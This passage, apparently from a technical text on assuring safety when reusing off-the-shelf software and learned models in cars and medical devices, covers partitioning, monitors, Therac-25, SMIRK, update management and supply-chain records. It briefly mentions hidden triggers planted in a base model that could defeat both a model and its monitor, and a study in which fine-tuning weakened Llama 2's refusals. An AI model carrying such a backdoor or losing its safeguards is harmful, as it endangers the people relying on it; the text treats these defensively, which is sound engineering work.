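A partition is a boundary that keeps a component's failures from spreading to other software on the same computer. It is meant to provide freedom from interference, which means that failures in one component don't spread to another with stricter safety requirements.

Suppose a car's computer runs both an off-the-shelf map program and a braking function. The processor's memory management unit, a circuit that checks every access to memory, can block the map program from overwriting the braking function's data. The operating system can reserve 2 milliseconds in every 10 for braking, so the map program cannot take that time even if it gets stuck in a loop. A communication gateway can restrict the map program to a few kinds of message at a fixed rate, to keep it from flooding the network or sending false brake commands.

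Partitioning does not protect against a wrong answer that arrives through a permitted channel. If the map program reports a limit of 130 km/h on a street where the limit is 30, the car may speed up even though every partition is working correctly. Partitions also depend on the operating system and processor that enforce them, and a fault in either can remove all the boundaries. Even with separate memory, two programs may compete for the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and the braking function may then need more than its allotted 2 milliseconds. Adding a second computer removes most of these shared parts, though the two computers often still share a power supply and network.

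Partitioning works as well for a neural network as for any other program, because it does not depend on how the component works inside. But engineers have to extend the boundary to the graphics processor or other accelerator that runs the network, since that hardware may have its own access to memory.

### Wrappers

A wrapper is code that surrounds a component and restricts its inputs, outputs or available functions. An integrator that needs 3 of a library's 200 functions can write a wrapper that exposes only those 3 to the rest of the program. The wrapper can also reject inputs that robustness tests showed to be dangerous, such as a null pointer. On Ariane 501, a wrapper that capped the horizontal velocity value at the largest number the 16-bit format could hold would probably have kept the guidance unit running.

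That example also shows the weakness of wrappers. The Ariane programmers left the value unprotected because they believed it could not overflow, so they would have had no reason to write a wrapper for it either. A wrapper stops only the bad inputs that somebody has thought of. It does not correct a wrong result from a valid input, and it has no effect on code that calls the library directly.

A wrapper around a model that processes camera images can check that each image has the right size, is recent and is not completely black, but it cannot use a simple rule to check whether the image shows something the model has learned to recognise.

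### Plausibility checks and watchdogs

A plausibility check compares a component's output with what is physically or logically possible. If a wheel-speed program's output drops from 60 km/h to zero in 20 milliseconds, the car would have had to slow down at about 85 times the acceleration of gravity, so a check on the rate of change would catch the error. That check would miss a steady reading of 52 km/h when the true speed was 60, so the integrator might also compare the output with a second sensor.

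A watchdog detects when software stops. The component has to reset a timer regularly, and if it doesn't, the watchdog restarts it or puts the system into a safe state. But a program can keep resetting the timer while the part that does the useful work has frozen, so Bishop and colleagues also suggest feeding the component test inputs while it runs. For instance, a monitor could send a known sensor message once a second and check that the expected reading comes back. This detects a frozen component, but not one that handles the test message correctly and other messages wrongly.

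### Diverse channels

Two copies of the same software have the same systematic faults, so some designs use two different products for the same task. If one operating system crashes on a leap second, the other may keep running. When the two disagree, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A factory machine can stop when this happens, but a car on a motorway needs a third channel to decide between them, or a fallback that is safe whichever one is right.

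Diversity does not protect against a mistake in the requirements that both suppliers followed, or in a library that both products contain. Two pedestrian detectors from different publishers may also have learned from the same public images, with wrong labels and too few wheelchair users.

### Interlocks, and what the Therac-25 lost

An interlock physically prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds. A switch on the door of a radiation treatment room can cut off the beam whenever the door opens, whatever the software commands. The designer of the switch does not need to know about the software's faults, which makes interlocks especially useful with SOUP. An interlock prevents only the hazard it senses. The door switch protects anyone who walks in, but not a patient who is receiving the wrong dose. A switch can also stick, so someone has to test it regularly.

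The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen when a manufacturer reuses software but removes hardware interlocks. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six people, as Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*. Its maker, AECL, had previously worked on the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which added computer control to older machines that could run without it. Both kept the usual hardware interlocks. AECL reused some of their software in the Therac-25 but replaced many of the interlocks with software checks.

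The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because the equipment that produced and evened out the X-rays absorbed so much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. Software both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

In March 1986, the operator of a radiotherapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. According to the engineering magazine Create Digital, the turntable ended up in the wrong position if an operator changed the mode during the eight seconds the machine took to set itself up. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The display showed a large underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the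 machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but that its interlocks limited the consequences. Nobody recognised the error in the Therac-20 until after people had died in the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but AECL carried over only the software. Even the Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident.

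AECL's 1983 safety analysis could not have revealed the danger, because it left out software errors. It gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ without justification. After the accidents, AECL had to add hardware safeguards against software errors.

Leveson and Turner, like Albertella and Sherwood, see safety as a property of the whole system, and they add that rewriting a program is sometimes safer than reusing it. Their work also implies that an integrator relying on records of past use should find out what caught the component's failures in the old system, and should count every interlock activation as a software failure. A driver-assistance model moved to a driverless car loses its interlock in much the same way, because there is no longer a driver to correct it.

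Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. An integrator that relies on an interlock should therefore trace the whole path from sensor to actuator and check that it does not include the component the interlock guards against.

### DUST-EXPERT's defences

Developers can also guard against faulty tools before release. DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises factories on explosive dusts, used seven pieces of existing software, only some of which ran on the customer's computer. Its developers wrote down how each could fail dangerously and what would catch the failure.

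| Component | Dangerous failure | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| IFAD toolbox, for the formal specification and test data | The specification does not meet the requirements | Acceptance tests, trial runs of the specification, proofs of safety properties |
| | Wrong expected results for tests | The program would need a matching error to hide this |
| | Missed errors in data types | Checks on the Prolog code |
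| Prolog system | Faulty code | Static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Visual C++ | Faulty code, or untested code that goes unnoticed | Static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Visual Test, for automatic interface tests | Missed failures | Manual tests, tests by the Health and Safety Executive |
| Prolog static checkers | Missed faults in the code | Acceptance tests, statistical tests |
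| Prolog coverage tool | Missed untested code | Acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| Microsoft Windows | Failure to display results or reach files | The user sees a crash or freeze |

The table makes it easy to check that every component has a defence, and it shows how much depends on a few of those defences. Acceptance tests protect against failures of five of the seven components, and statistical tests against four. The toolbox also generated data for the statistical tests, so a fault in it could weaken a defence against failures of several other components. The developers argued that a wrong expected result would normally disagree with the program's output and so be noticed. This argument is convincing for an isolated error in the toolbox, but less so for a mistake in the specification, because the program and the expected results would both follow it.

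During use, DUST-EXPERT also relied on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If two measurements are 100.1 and 100.0, each accurate to within 0.05, their difference could be anything from 0 to 0.2. A single result of 0.1 would hide this uncertainty, whereas a wide range shows that the calculation has become unstable. Access controls protected the databases of dusts and calculation methods from unauthorised changes.

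### Why the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a component fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any of them, the system fails dangerously with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

Now suppose the monitor cannot detect a tenth of the component's failures at all, perhaps because both use the same faulty sensor. It still misses only 1 per cent of the rest. The probability becomes:

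0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

This is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the first figure. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the failures it can detect reduces the result only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, whereas halving the share it cannot detect reduces it to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The integrator therefore gains much more by finding out what the component and monitor have in common than by improving the monitor generally. Fault injection could easily miss the problem, because the monitor will detect 99 per cent of the injected faults if none of them belongs to the undetectable tenth.

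Channels can also fail together when they share no parts, because some inputs are hard for any design. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, sets out a formula by Littlewood and Miller for the probability that two channels, A and B, both fail:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the probabilities that each channel fails on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. If 1 per cent of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and none of the others, each has an overall failure probability of 10⁻³. Both fail on one difficult demand in 100, or one demand in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall probabilities. The same applies to a component and its monitor. The covariance is hard to estimate because engineers would need to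 know which demands are difficult for each channel.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to avoid estimating the covariance in some systems. Either of two channels can bring such a system to a safe state. Channel A is an ordinary complex program that presumably contains faults, so engineers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults.

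The system fails only when both channels fail, which never happens if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, the cautious assumption is that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most the probability that A fails on a demand multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the bound is 10⁻⁵.

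This multiplication is valid, unlike multiplying two failure rates, because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next and so cannot depend on how difficult a demand is. The two figures themselves are still uncertain. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still depend on each other, for example if the assessor suspects that both teams misread the same requirement.

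For example, suppose the assessor thinks the requirements are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are good, A fails on 0.02 per cent of demands and B has a 0.2 per cent chance of being imperfect. If they are bad, the figures are 0.18 and 1.8 per cent. The averages are still 0.1 and 1 per cent, but the correct bound is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, nearly two-thirds higher than the product of the averages. Zhao and colleagues also extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have a very small chance of failure.

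A complex learned component could serve as channel A but probably not as channel B, which would have to meet a complete specification to count as perfect. The argument also leaves out false alarms. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash.

### ASIL decomposition

Under ISO 26262, an integrator may divide a safety requirement between two redundant elements, each able to fulfil it alone, and develop them to lower ASILs. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one with no ASIL, which engineers label QM because ordinary quality management is enough. The label B(D) marks an ASIL B requirement that came from dividing an ASIL D one. Engineers still integrate and test the combined elements at ASIL D.

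The two elements have to be sufficiently independent. Independence rules out failures that spread from one element to the other, and also common causes that defeat both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, compiler or sensor. Freedom from interference is not enough because it rules out only failures that spread. The integrator has to look for common causes and remove or control them.

Suppose a carmaker divides an ASIL D braking requirement between a radar program and a camera program, both at ASIL B, and runs them on one computer. If a fault in the operating system could stop both, the operating system has to meet ASIL D. Red Hat's operating system, which is certified to ASIL B, would not be sufficient, though it might suit either program alone.

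A carmaker may hope to put a downloaded model on the QM side of a decomposition into ASIL D and QM. This works if a conventional monitor at ASIL D can meet the safety requirement by itself, for example a requirement to stay below a certain speed. If the requirement is to brake for pedestrians, the monitor also has to recognise pedestrians, so it poses the same difficulty as the model. Decomposition also deals with malfunctions, whereas a neural network that fails to recognise someone without malfunctioning falls mainly under ISO 21448.

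In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose building the principle into the model. Separate branches of a neural network would process camera images and lidar (laser distance) measurements, and the network would then combine the results in a shared internal representation. If the camera failed, the lidar branch should still supply useful information. They did not test the idea, and they leave proof that the branches are independent to future work.

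The proposed implementation converts the lidar measurements into an image aligned with the camera's view, fuses it with the camera image, and sends the result through a single network. An error in the alignment or in the network's weights could therefore affect both sources. The design may well tolerate a dirty lens better, but that alone would not justify a lower ASIL for either branch.

### Monitors for learned components

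A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a component during operation and triggers a safe response if a check fails. It works well if engineers can state simply what a safe output is. Suppose a model chooses a car's speed. Conventional code can cap the speed at the legal limit. It can also calculate the stopping distance, which is about 14 metres for a car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 50 km/h, and start braking before the gap to the vehicle ahead becomes too short. The monitor needs accurate speed and distance measurements, but no information about how the model chose the speed. It might be simple enough to serve as Littlewood and Rushby's channel B.

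A missed pedestrian is much harder to catch. When a pedestrian detector misses someone, it gives the same output as it would for an empty road, so no rule about that output alone can reveal the error. A monitor can flag a person who was detected in five consecutive images and not in the sixth, but it cannot flag a person who was never detected unless it has its own way of finding people, which will have errors of its own.

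Engineers can sometimes replace the requirement with an easier one. A car that must not hit any solid object can use radar or lidar to detect obstacles without identifying them, much as a laser scanner protects people near a warehouse robot. The car will then brake unnecessarily more often, for plastic bags, steam and metal drain covers. This may be acceptable at low speed, but it may create a new hazard on a motorway. A language model also fails in other ways, such as late answers and refusals, and these failures need a fallback too.

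### SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking demonstrator

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system, created by Swedish companies and the research institute RISE to demonstrate a complete safety case for a learned component. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its conditions are mild: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. It makes each decision in stages:

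1. Radar detects an object and conventional code calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the next stage begins.
2. A neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network judges whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the result makes physical sense, for instance that the pedestrian is not flying.
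5. If every check agrees, SMIRK brakes.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it has learned only from the training images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

Engineers who had not helped develop the pedestrian detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images of pedestrians and simple shapes, such as cubes and pyramids. The safety requirements allowed 0.1 false detections per 100 images at distances up to 80 metres. The detector alone produced 0.21, but adding the autoencoder reduced this to 0.015. The autoencoder rejected all the shapes. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whose position or size the detector had marked with an inaccurate box, and braking for them would have been right.

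The developers then ran the whole system through 25 situations with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape, in the original 13 runs or in 13 more with slightly altered speeds and distances. Even if those 26 runs had been a random sample of real encounters, the true rate of unnecessary braking could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

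When the developers gave the autoencoder the whole image, the background hid the differences between people and shapes, so they gave it only the area around the detected object. At close range it still could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a pedestrian, and SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away.

The autoencoder protects against unnecessary braking, which the developers considered almost impossible for a driver to counteract. It offers no protection against a missed pedestrian, because it runs only after the first network has detected one. It could even cause a miss, because SMIRK ignores a real pedestrian for the rest of the encounter if the autoencoder classifies that person as unfamiliar. Both networks were also trained on the same simulated images, which contained only three adult figures. Even so, they missed a child in only 0.81 per cent of images within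 50 metres, but a person in a wheelchair is outside the conditions SMIRK was designed for.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's autoencoder is one of many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data that a model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews these methods and uses traffic signs to explain what they have to find. A Chinese sign is outside the intended use of a car for the European market. A rare European sign is within that use, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data did contain. A detector that only compares new images with the training data would accept that sign as familiar, although the model will get it wrong.

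Some detectors use the model's own calculations. The simplest gives a warning when an image classifier's highest score is low. In one comparison that Hodge and colleagues describe, this method did best overall, although no method was best for every model and data set. It needs almost no extra computing, but it gives no warning when the network is confident about an unfamiliar image. Other detectors, such as SMIRK's autoencoder, are separate algorithms. Hodge and colleagues call these detectors "wrappers", although the detectors judge whether an input is familiar and need not restrict what the component can do.

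Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they closely resemble the training data. A car is far more likely to encounter an electric scooter than a sofa, but the scooter may be harder to recognise as unfamiliar because it looks more like a bicycle, especially at dusk. In one study in the review, CLIP, a pre-trained model that relates images to words, detected such objects with over 90 per cent accuracy. However, it had been given the names of the unfamiliar classes, so the method helps only with objects that someone has foreseen.

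In tests of 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, performance fell clearly when the training labels contained mistakes, and many methods could not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat accuracy at this task as a measure of safety. An unfamiliar input may be harmless, such as a car in a new colour, and a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time can still allow serious accidents. A detector that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images would also raise 360 false alarms an hour at 10 images a second. The integrator could require several alarms in a row before the car responds, but every extra image delays the response to a real danger. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as slowing down, because a driver who has not been paying attention cannot take over at once.

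### When the monitor and the model share a base

Pre-trained models make a good monitor easy to build, but using the same model in the monitor and the component it checks creates a new common cause of failure. A carmaker might adapt CLIP both to recognise road users and to check whether each image is familiar. Suppose that in fog CLIP gives images of a cyclist and a signpost nearly the same numerical representation. The recogniser then reports the cyclist as a signpost, and the monitor detects nothing unusual, because both rely on a representation that has lost the information needed to distinguish a cyclist from a signpost.

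Some of the evidence that Hodge and colleagues collect makes it realistic to worry that a model and monitor with the same base could fail together. Detectors that use the model's own features depend closely on that model's performance. Models derived from CLIP do worse when conditions such as lighting change, and even slight noise can sharply reduce the accuracy of large pre-trained models. This evidence doesn't measure how often shared failures happen, but it suggests that they may happen in exactly the conditions for which the carmaker installed the monitor. A trigger that an attacker hid in the base could also affect both.

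A monitor with a different pre-trained base from the component's is more independent than one that shares it, though the two bases may have been trained on many of the same internet images. A radar check is more independent still because it uses neither the images nor the weights, but it can only detect that something solid is in the way, not whether it is a cyclist or a signpost.

The integrator can directly measure part of the overlap between the model's failures and the monitor's by running the monitor on images where the model has failed and counting how many it accepts. If the monitor accepts 60 of 300 images in which the model missed a pedestrian, its miss rate on these failures is 20 per cent, even if it misses only 1 per cent of the artificially damaged images in its publisher's tests. If the model fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000, the probability that it does so and the monitor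 misses it is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, rather than the 10⁻⁵ implied by the publisher's tests. The true probability may be higher, because the 300 images include only the kinds of failure that somebody has already found.

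## Updates, known defects and what suppliers must disclose

An integrator accepts one version of a component, in one configuration, on the evidence available at the time. The product may then stay in use for 15 years, while the supplier finds faults, issues new versions and eventually stops supporting the old ones. Each time, the integrator has to decide whether its safety case still holds.

### Following a component's defects

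The integrator first records exactly what is in the product, including the component's version number, settings and patches, and the compiler and libraries used to build it. It also keeps its own copy of everything recorded, so engineers can rebuild and retest the accepted version after the supplier withdraws it.

Bishop and colleagues advise integrators to get access to the supplier's fault history as an early warning, and to collect problem reports and circulate them across the organisation. Circulating reports takes little effort but is easy to neglect. If a company's tractor engineers discover that a library loses messages under heavy load, its lorry engineers need to know, even if the supplier never publishes the fault.

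Suppliers usually rank defects by how much they trouble a typical customer, which may have little to do with safety. The integrator therefore asks whether the conditions that trigger a defect can arise in its own system, what hazard could follow, and whether an existing safeguard would catch the failure. The table shows how a carmaker might judge three invented defects in a library that receives radar messages for the brakes.

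| Defect | Supplier's ranking | Effect in the car | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The built-in web server crashes on a damaged request | Critical | None, because the carmaker's build leaves out the web server | Record the reason and do nothing |
| Each reconnection loses 40 bytes of memory | Minor | With 64 kilobytes to spare and ten reconnections an hour, memory runs out after almost seven days of continuous running | Do nothing for private cars, which restart on every journey; schedule restarts for driverless taxis |
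| The library may deliver an old message as new | Minor | The brakes could act on an outdated distance | Check the age of each message at once, then install the correction |

A reported fault can reopen a safety case even if nobody changes the product. For DUST-EXPERT, the advisory program on explosive dusts, faults in components that affected the running program, such as Windows, could do this. A fault in a test tool should also reopen the case, because an earlier test result may have been wrong.

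### Deciding on an update

Installing a correction removes a known fault but may introduce unknown ones, and a release that also adds functions can lose much of the reliability the old version had gained, so a release that contains only corrections is usually the better choice. If the supplier doesn't offer one, the integrator can ask it to apply just the needed correction to the old version. With open-source code, the integrator can do this itself, but then nobody else is testing that version in daily use.

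Security strengthens the case for updating. A fault triggered only by a rare coincidence may not cause a failure for years, but attackers can deliberately trigger a vulnerability once it is published.

After installing an update, engineers compare the two releases, trace what depends on the changed parts, and repeat the tests for all of it. They also rerun a fixed set of tests for the safety requirements and measure timing and memory again. Default settings may have changed, and a wrapper written for the old version may no longer block the right inputs. Even a one-line correction warrants these checks, because a small change brought down American long-distance telephone service.

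After support ends, the component still has defects, but nobody lists newly discovered ones. The integrator can pay for extended support, maintain the component itself, isolate it more strictly or replace it. Maintaining it requires the source code and people who understand it, so a cautious buyer arranges at purchase for the supplier to deposit the code with a third party. Suppose a carmaker sells a model for seven years and the last cars stay on the road for another 15. Five years of support would cover less than a quarter of the 22 years during which the carmaker is responsible for the component.

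### Gaps in suppliers' evidence

All this depends on what the supplier tells the integrator. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, describe large military projects with many suppliers, in which the integrator often has to do a great deal of expensive extra work to complete the safety case. They give four causes:

- suppliers differ in what they consider an acceptable approach to software safety;
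- they provide too little evidence;
- they do not understand how their software could contribute to hazards in the finished aircraft, ship or vehicle;
- they claim to have developed "safe software" without sufficiently demonstrating or justifying it.

The third cause is partly the integrator's responsibility. A supplier can work out how its software might fail, but not what the failure would do to a system it has never seen. Hawkins and Kelly therefore want the integrator to tell each supplier early which hazards its software could contribute to and how critical each contribution is. The supplier then has to show, among other things, that the software meets its safety requirements and that somebody has looked for hazardous ways it could fail. A supplier that followed a standard such as IEC 61508 explains how its existing evidence covers these points and plans how to fill any gaps.

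This division of work is sensible, but the strictest level of the framework is unrealistic. For the most critical contributions, Hawkins and Kelly ask for absolute assurance that the software contains no development errors. Testing cannot provide that assurance for a commercial operating system, let alone for a neural network. The framework also depends on a supplier that will listen, and the publisher of a free model may not know that a carmaker has downloaded it.

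### Why a model's errors cannot be patched one at a time

Models rarely come with a defect list, so the integrator has to build one that gives the measured error rate for each condition and the model version it applies to. For example, an entry might record that version 2 of a pedestrian detector often misses people under umbrellas.

Fixing that defect is even harder. If the developers add pictures of people under umbrellas to the training data and retrain the model, they may change every weight, and the detector may get worse at something else.

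Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) measured a related effect in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They adapted pre-trained image models to new tasks by training either all the weights or only the final layer. Over ten data sets, training all the weights gave about 2 percentage points more accuracy on images like those in the new training data, but about 7 points less on images that differed from them, such as sketches in place of photographs. An integrator that tested only on familiar images would have chosen the method that was less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

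Training the final layer first and then all the weights gave about 10 points higher accuracy on the unfamiliar images than ordinary training of all the weights. Careful technique can therefore reduce the damage, but the integrator still has to measure that damage and can do so only for conditions it thinks to test.

The same problem occurs in language models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on a public collection of ordinary instructions. They did not intend to weaken its refusals, but the share of harmful requests it answered in full rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent.

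An average can hide such changes. Suppose the old pedestrian detector misses 240 of 10,000 people in a test set and the retrained one misses 200. The retrained detector may have corrected 120 of the old misses and added 80 new ones. If the 80 are mostly children, the carmaker should reject the update even though it misses fewer people overall. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions person by person and examine everyone the old version found but the new one missed.

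Retraining is slow and its side effects are uncertain, so a workaround outside the model is often the better first response. The carmaker could lower the maximum speed in heavy rain, when umbrellas are common, or rely more on radar. It can then test the retrained model fully before releasing it.

### Hosted models that change or disappear

The provider of a hosted model may change it without asking the customer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in telling primes from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from about 50 to 76 per cent.

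The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person would ignore the marks, but a program that passes the answer straight to other software would stop working. So an update that most customers consider harmless can disable a safety-related function.

Providers also withdraw models. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced in April that it would remove the model, and removed it in July. Three months is very little time for a medical device manufacturer to choose a replacement, repeat the tests and obtain approval. A car manufacturer would have to do this several times in the life of one vehicle.

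American regulators have begun to consider the problem. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. Many of these devices rely on another company's technology, which that company may update after the device is on sale (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, 2026). Manufacturers may therefore have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

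Monitoring shows that something has changed, but not always why. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers often know little about the training data or architecture of generative AI models, which makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself. The paper imposes no requirements. For now, an integrator that needs stable behaviour should run a fixed copy of the model on hardware it controls, or obtain a contract that keeps one version available for as long as the product needs it.

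### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

If the manufacturer controls the retraining, the FDA can approve some changes in advance. A significant change to an approved device normally needs a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can later make them without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

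The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the method in detail. The changes should be few, specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer sets out how it will collect new data, what will trigger retraining, which results the new model must achieve and how it will inform users. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer must also test any properties that the change might unintentionally affect, because retraining is likely to cause problems there.

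Each new version has to perform acceptably compared with both the original device and the previous version. This guards against gradual decline. If each update were allowed to detect 1 per cent fewer emergencies than the last, ten updates that were each acceptable might together reduce detection too far.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained version that reduces false alarms if its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original's. If the new version also predicts instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

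The manufacturer must also follow its own method exactly. In an example about ventilator settings, the planned change was permissible, but the manufacturer needed a new application because it had to change its reference standard (the procedure that determines the right answers for the test cases). Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally be unlawful. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

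At least one manufacturer has used such a plan to update a working product, Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated model had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, on patients not in the training data. The developers also checked whether it was worse than the previous version by more than a set margin for subgroups of patients.

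Such plans are still unusual. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024, of which 28 (17 per cent) had such a plan.

A plan is most useful to a manufacturer that trains its own model. A manufacturer that adapts a downloaded model can still plan its own stage of training, but the FDA wants it to explain how the data for the first version relate to the data for later ones, and it may know nothing about the data used to train the base model. A plan cannot cover a hosted model that changes without notice, because the manufacturer neither chooses the changes nor tests them before they reach patients.

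No authority approves a car's software in this way, but a carmaker could agree a similar plan with its safety assessor. The plan might allow retraining on new images from the same camera, provided the new version misses no more pedestrians in any listed condition than the first version. Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn in service does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified at the first one.

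### Bills of materials and model cards

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their suppliers and versions. When someone discovers a fault in a library, a manufacturer with these lists can find every affected product in minutes. Without them, engineers may have to search each product's code, and may miss a library that another library depends on.

The two main formats for software bills of materials now cover models and data as well as code. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and the Linux Foundation's SPDX added separate profiles for AI and data sets in 2024. In 2025, cyber security agencies from the G7 countries outlined what such a list should contain for an AI system. For a pedestrian detector, the list might name the model file, the base model, the data sets used for pre-training and fine-tuning,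 and the training software. If a researcher later shows that one of those data sets contains manipulated images, the carmaker can tell which of its models might be affected.

The list's accuracy depends on what the publisher knows and is willing to reveal. A company that trained its model on images from the internet may be unable to identify them all, and one that copied another firm's model may not disclose it. A data set can also change while keeping the same name. Stirbu and colleagues explain that training data are often too large for version control, so developers store a description of where the data are and the code that processes them. If somebody corrects the labels at that location a year later, the description will still point there, but nobody can use it to reproduce the original training.

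A model card is a short document that describes a model for its users. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card should include the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and separate results for relevant groups of people or conditions. Separate results for day and night, for example, give a carmaker a useful starting point for its own tests. If the publisher states on the card that the model is "not intended for safety-critical use", the carmaker can expect the publisher to cite that statement after an accident.

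In practice, many model cards omit the information a safety engineer most needs. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. Publishers filled in the training section most consistently, and the limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left empty. St John Lynch and colleagues note that the FDA included a model card in an appendix to recent AI guidance, but that European standards do not require one.

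### What a hash or signature proves

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight in a model gives a different hash. If a carmaker records the hash of the file it tested, and every car checks its own copy against that hash before loading the model, the carmaker can be confident that the cars are running the same weights. The check doesn't detect faults that were already in the file when the carmaker tested it.

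A digital signature adds evidence about where a file came from. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. It protects against a stranger who replaces the model on a download site, but not against someone who has stolen the key or a dishonest employee who is allowed to use it.

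Neither method reveals anything about how the model learned. The publisher may have signed a model that has wrong labels in its training data or a hidden trigger from an earlier base model. A signed model card has the same limit, because the signature shows who made the claims but not whether they are true.

Hashes of the training data are more informative, because an inspector who later obtains the data can confirm that they match the record. But the developer could still have trained on other data. *AIBoMGen* (2026) addresses this by having a training platform independent of the developer record and sign the data, the settings and the resulting model. If the platform is trustworthy, the record shows which data were used in training. The record does not show that the data were suitable for recognising pedestrians, and it cannot be made for models that have already been trained.

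### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to disclose

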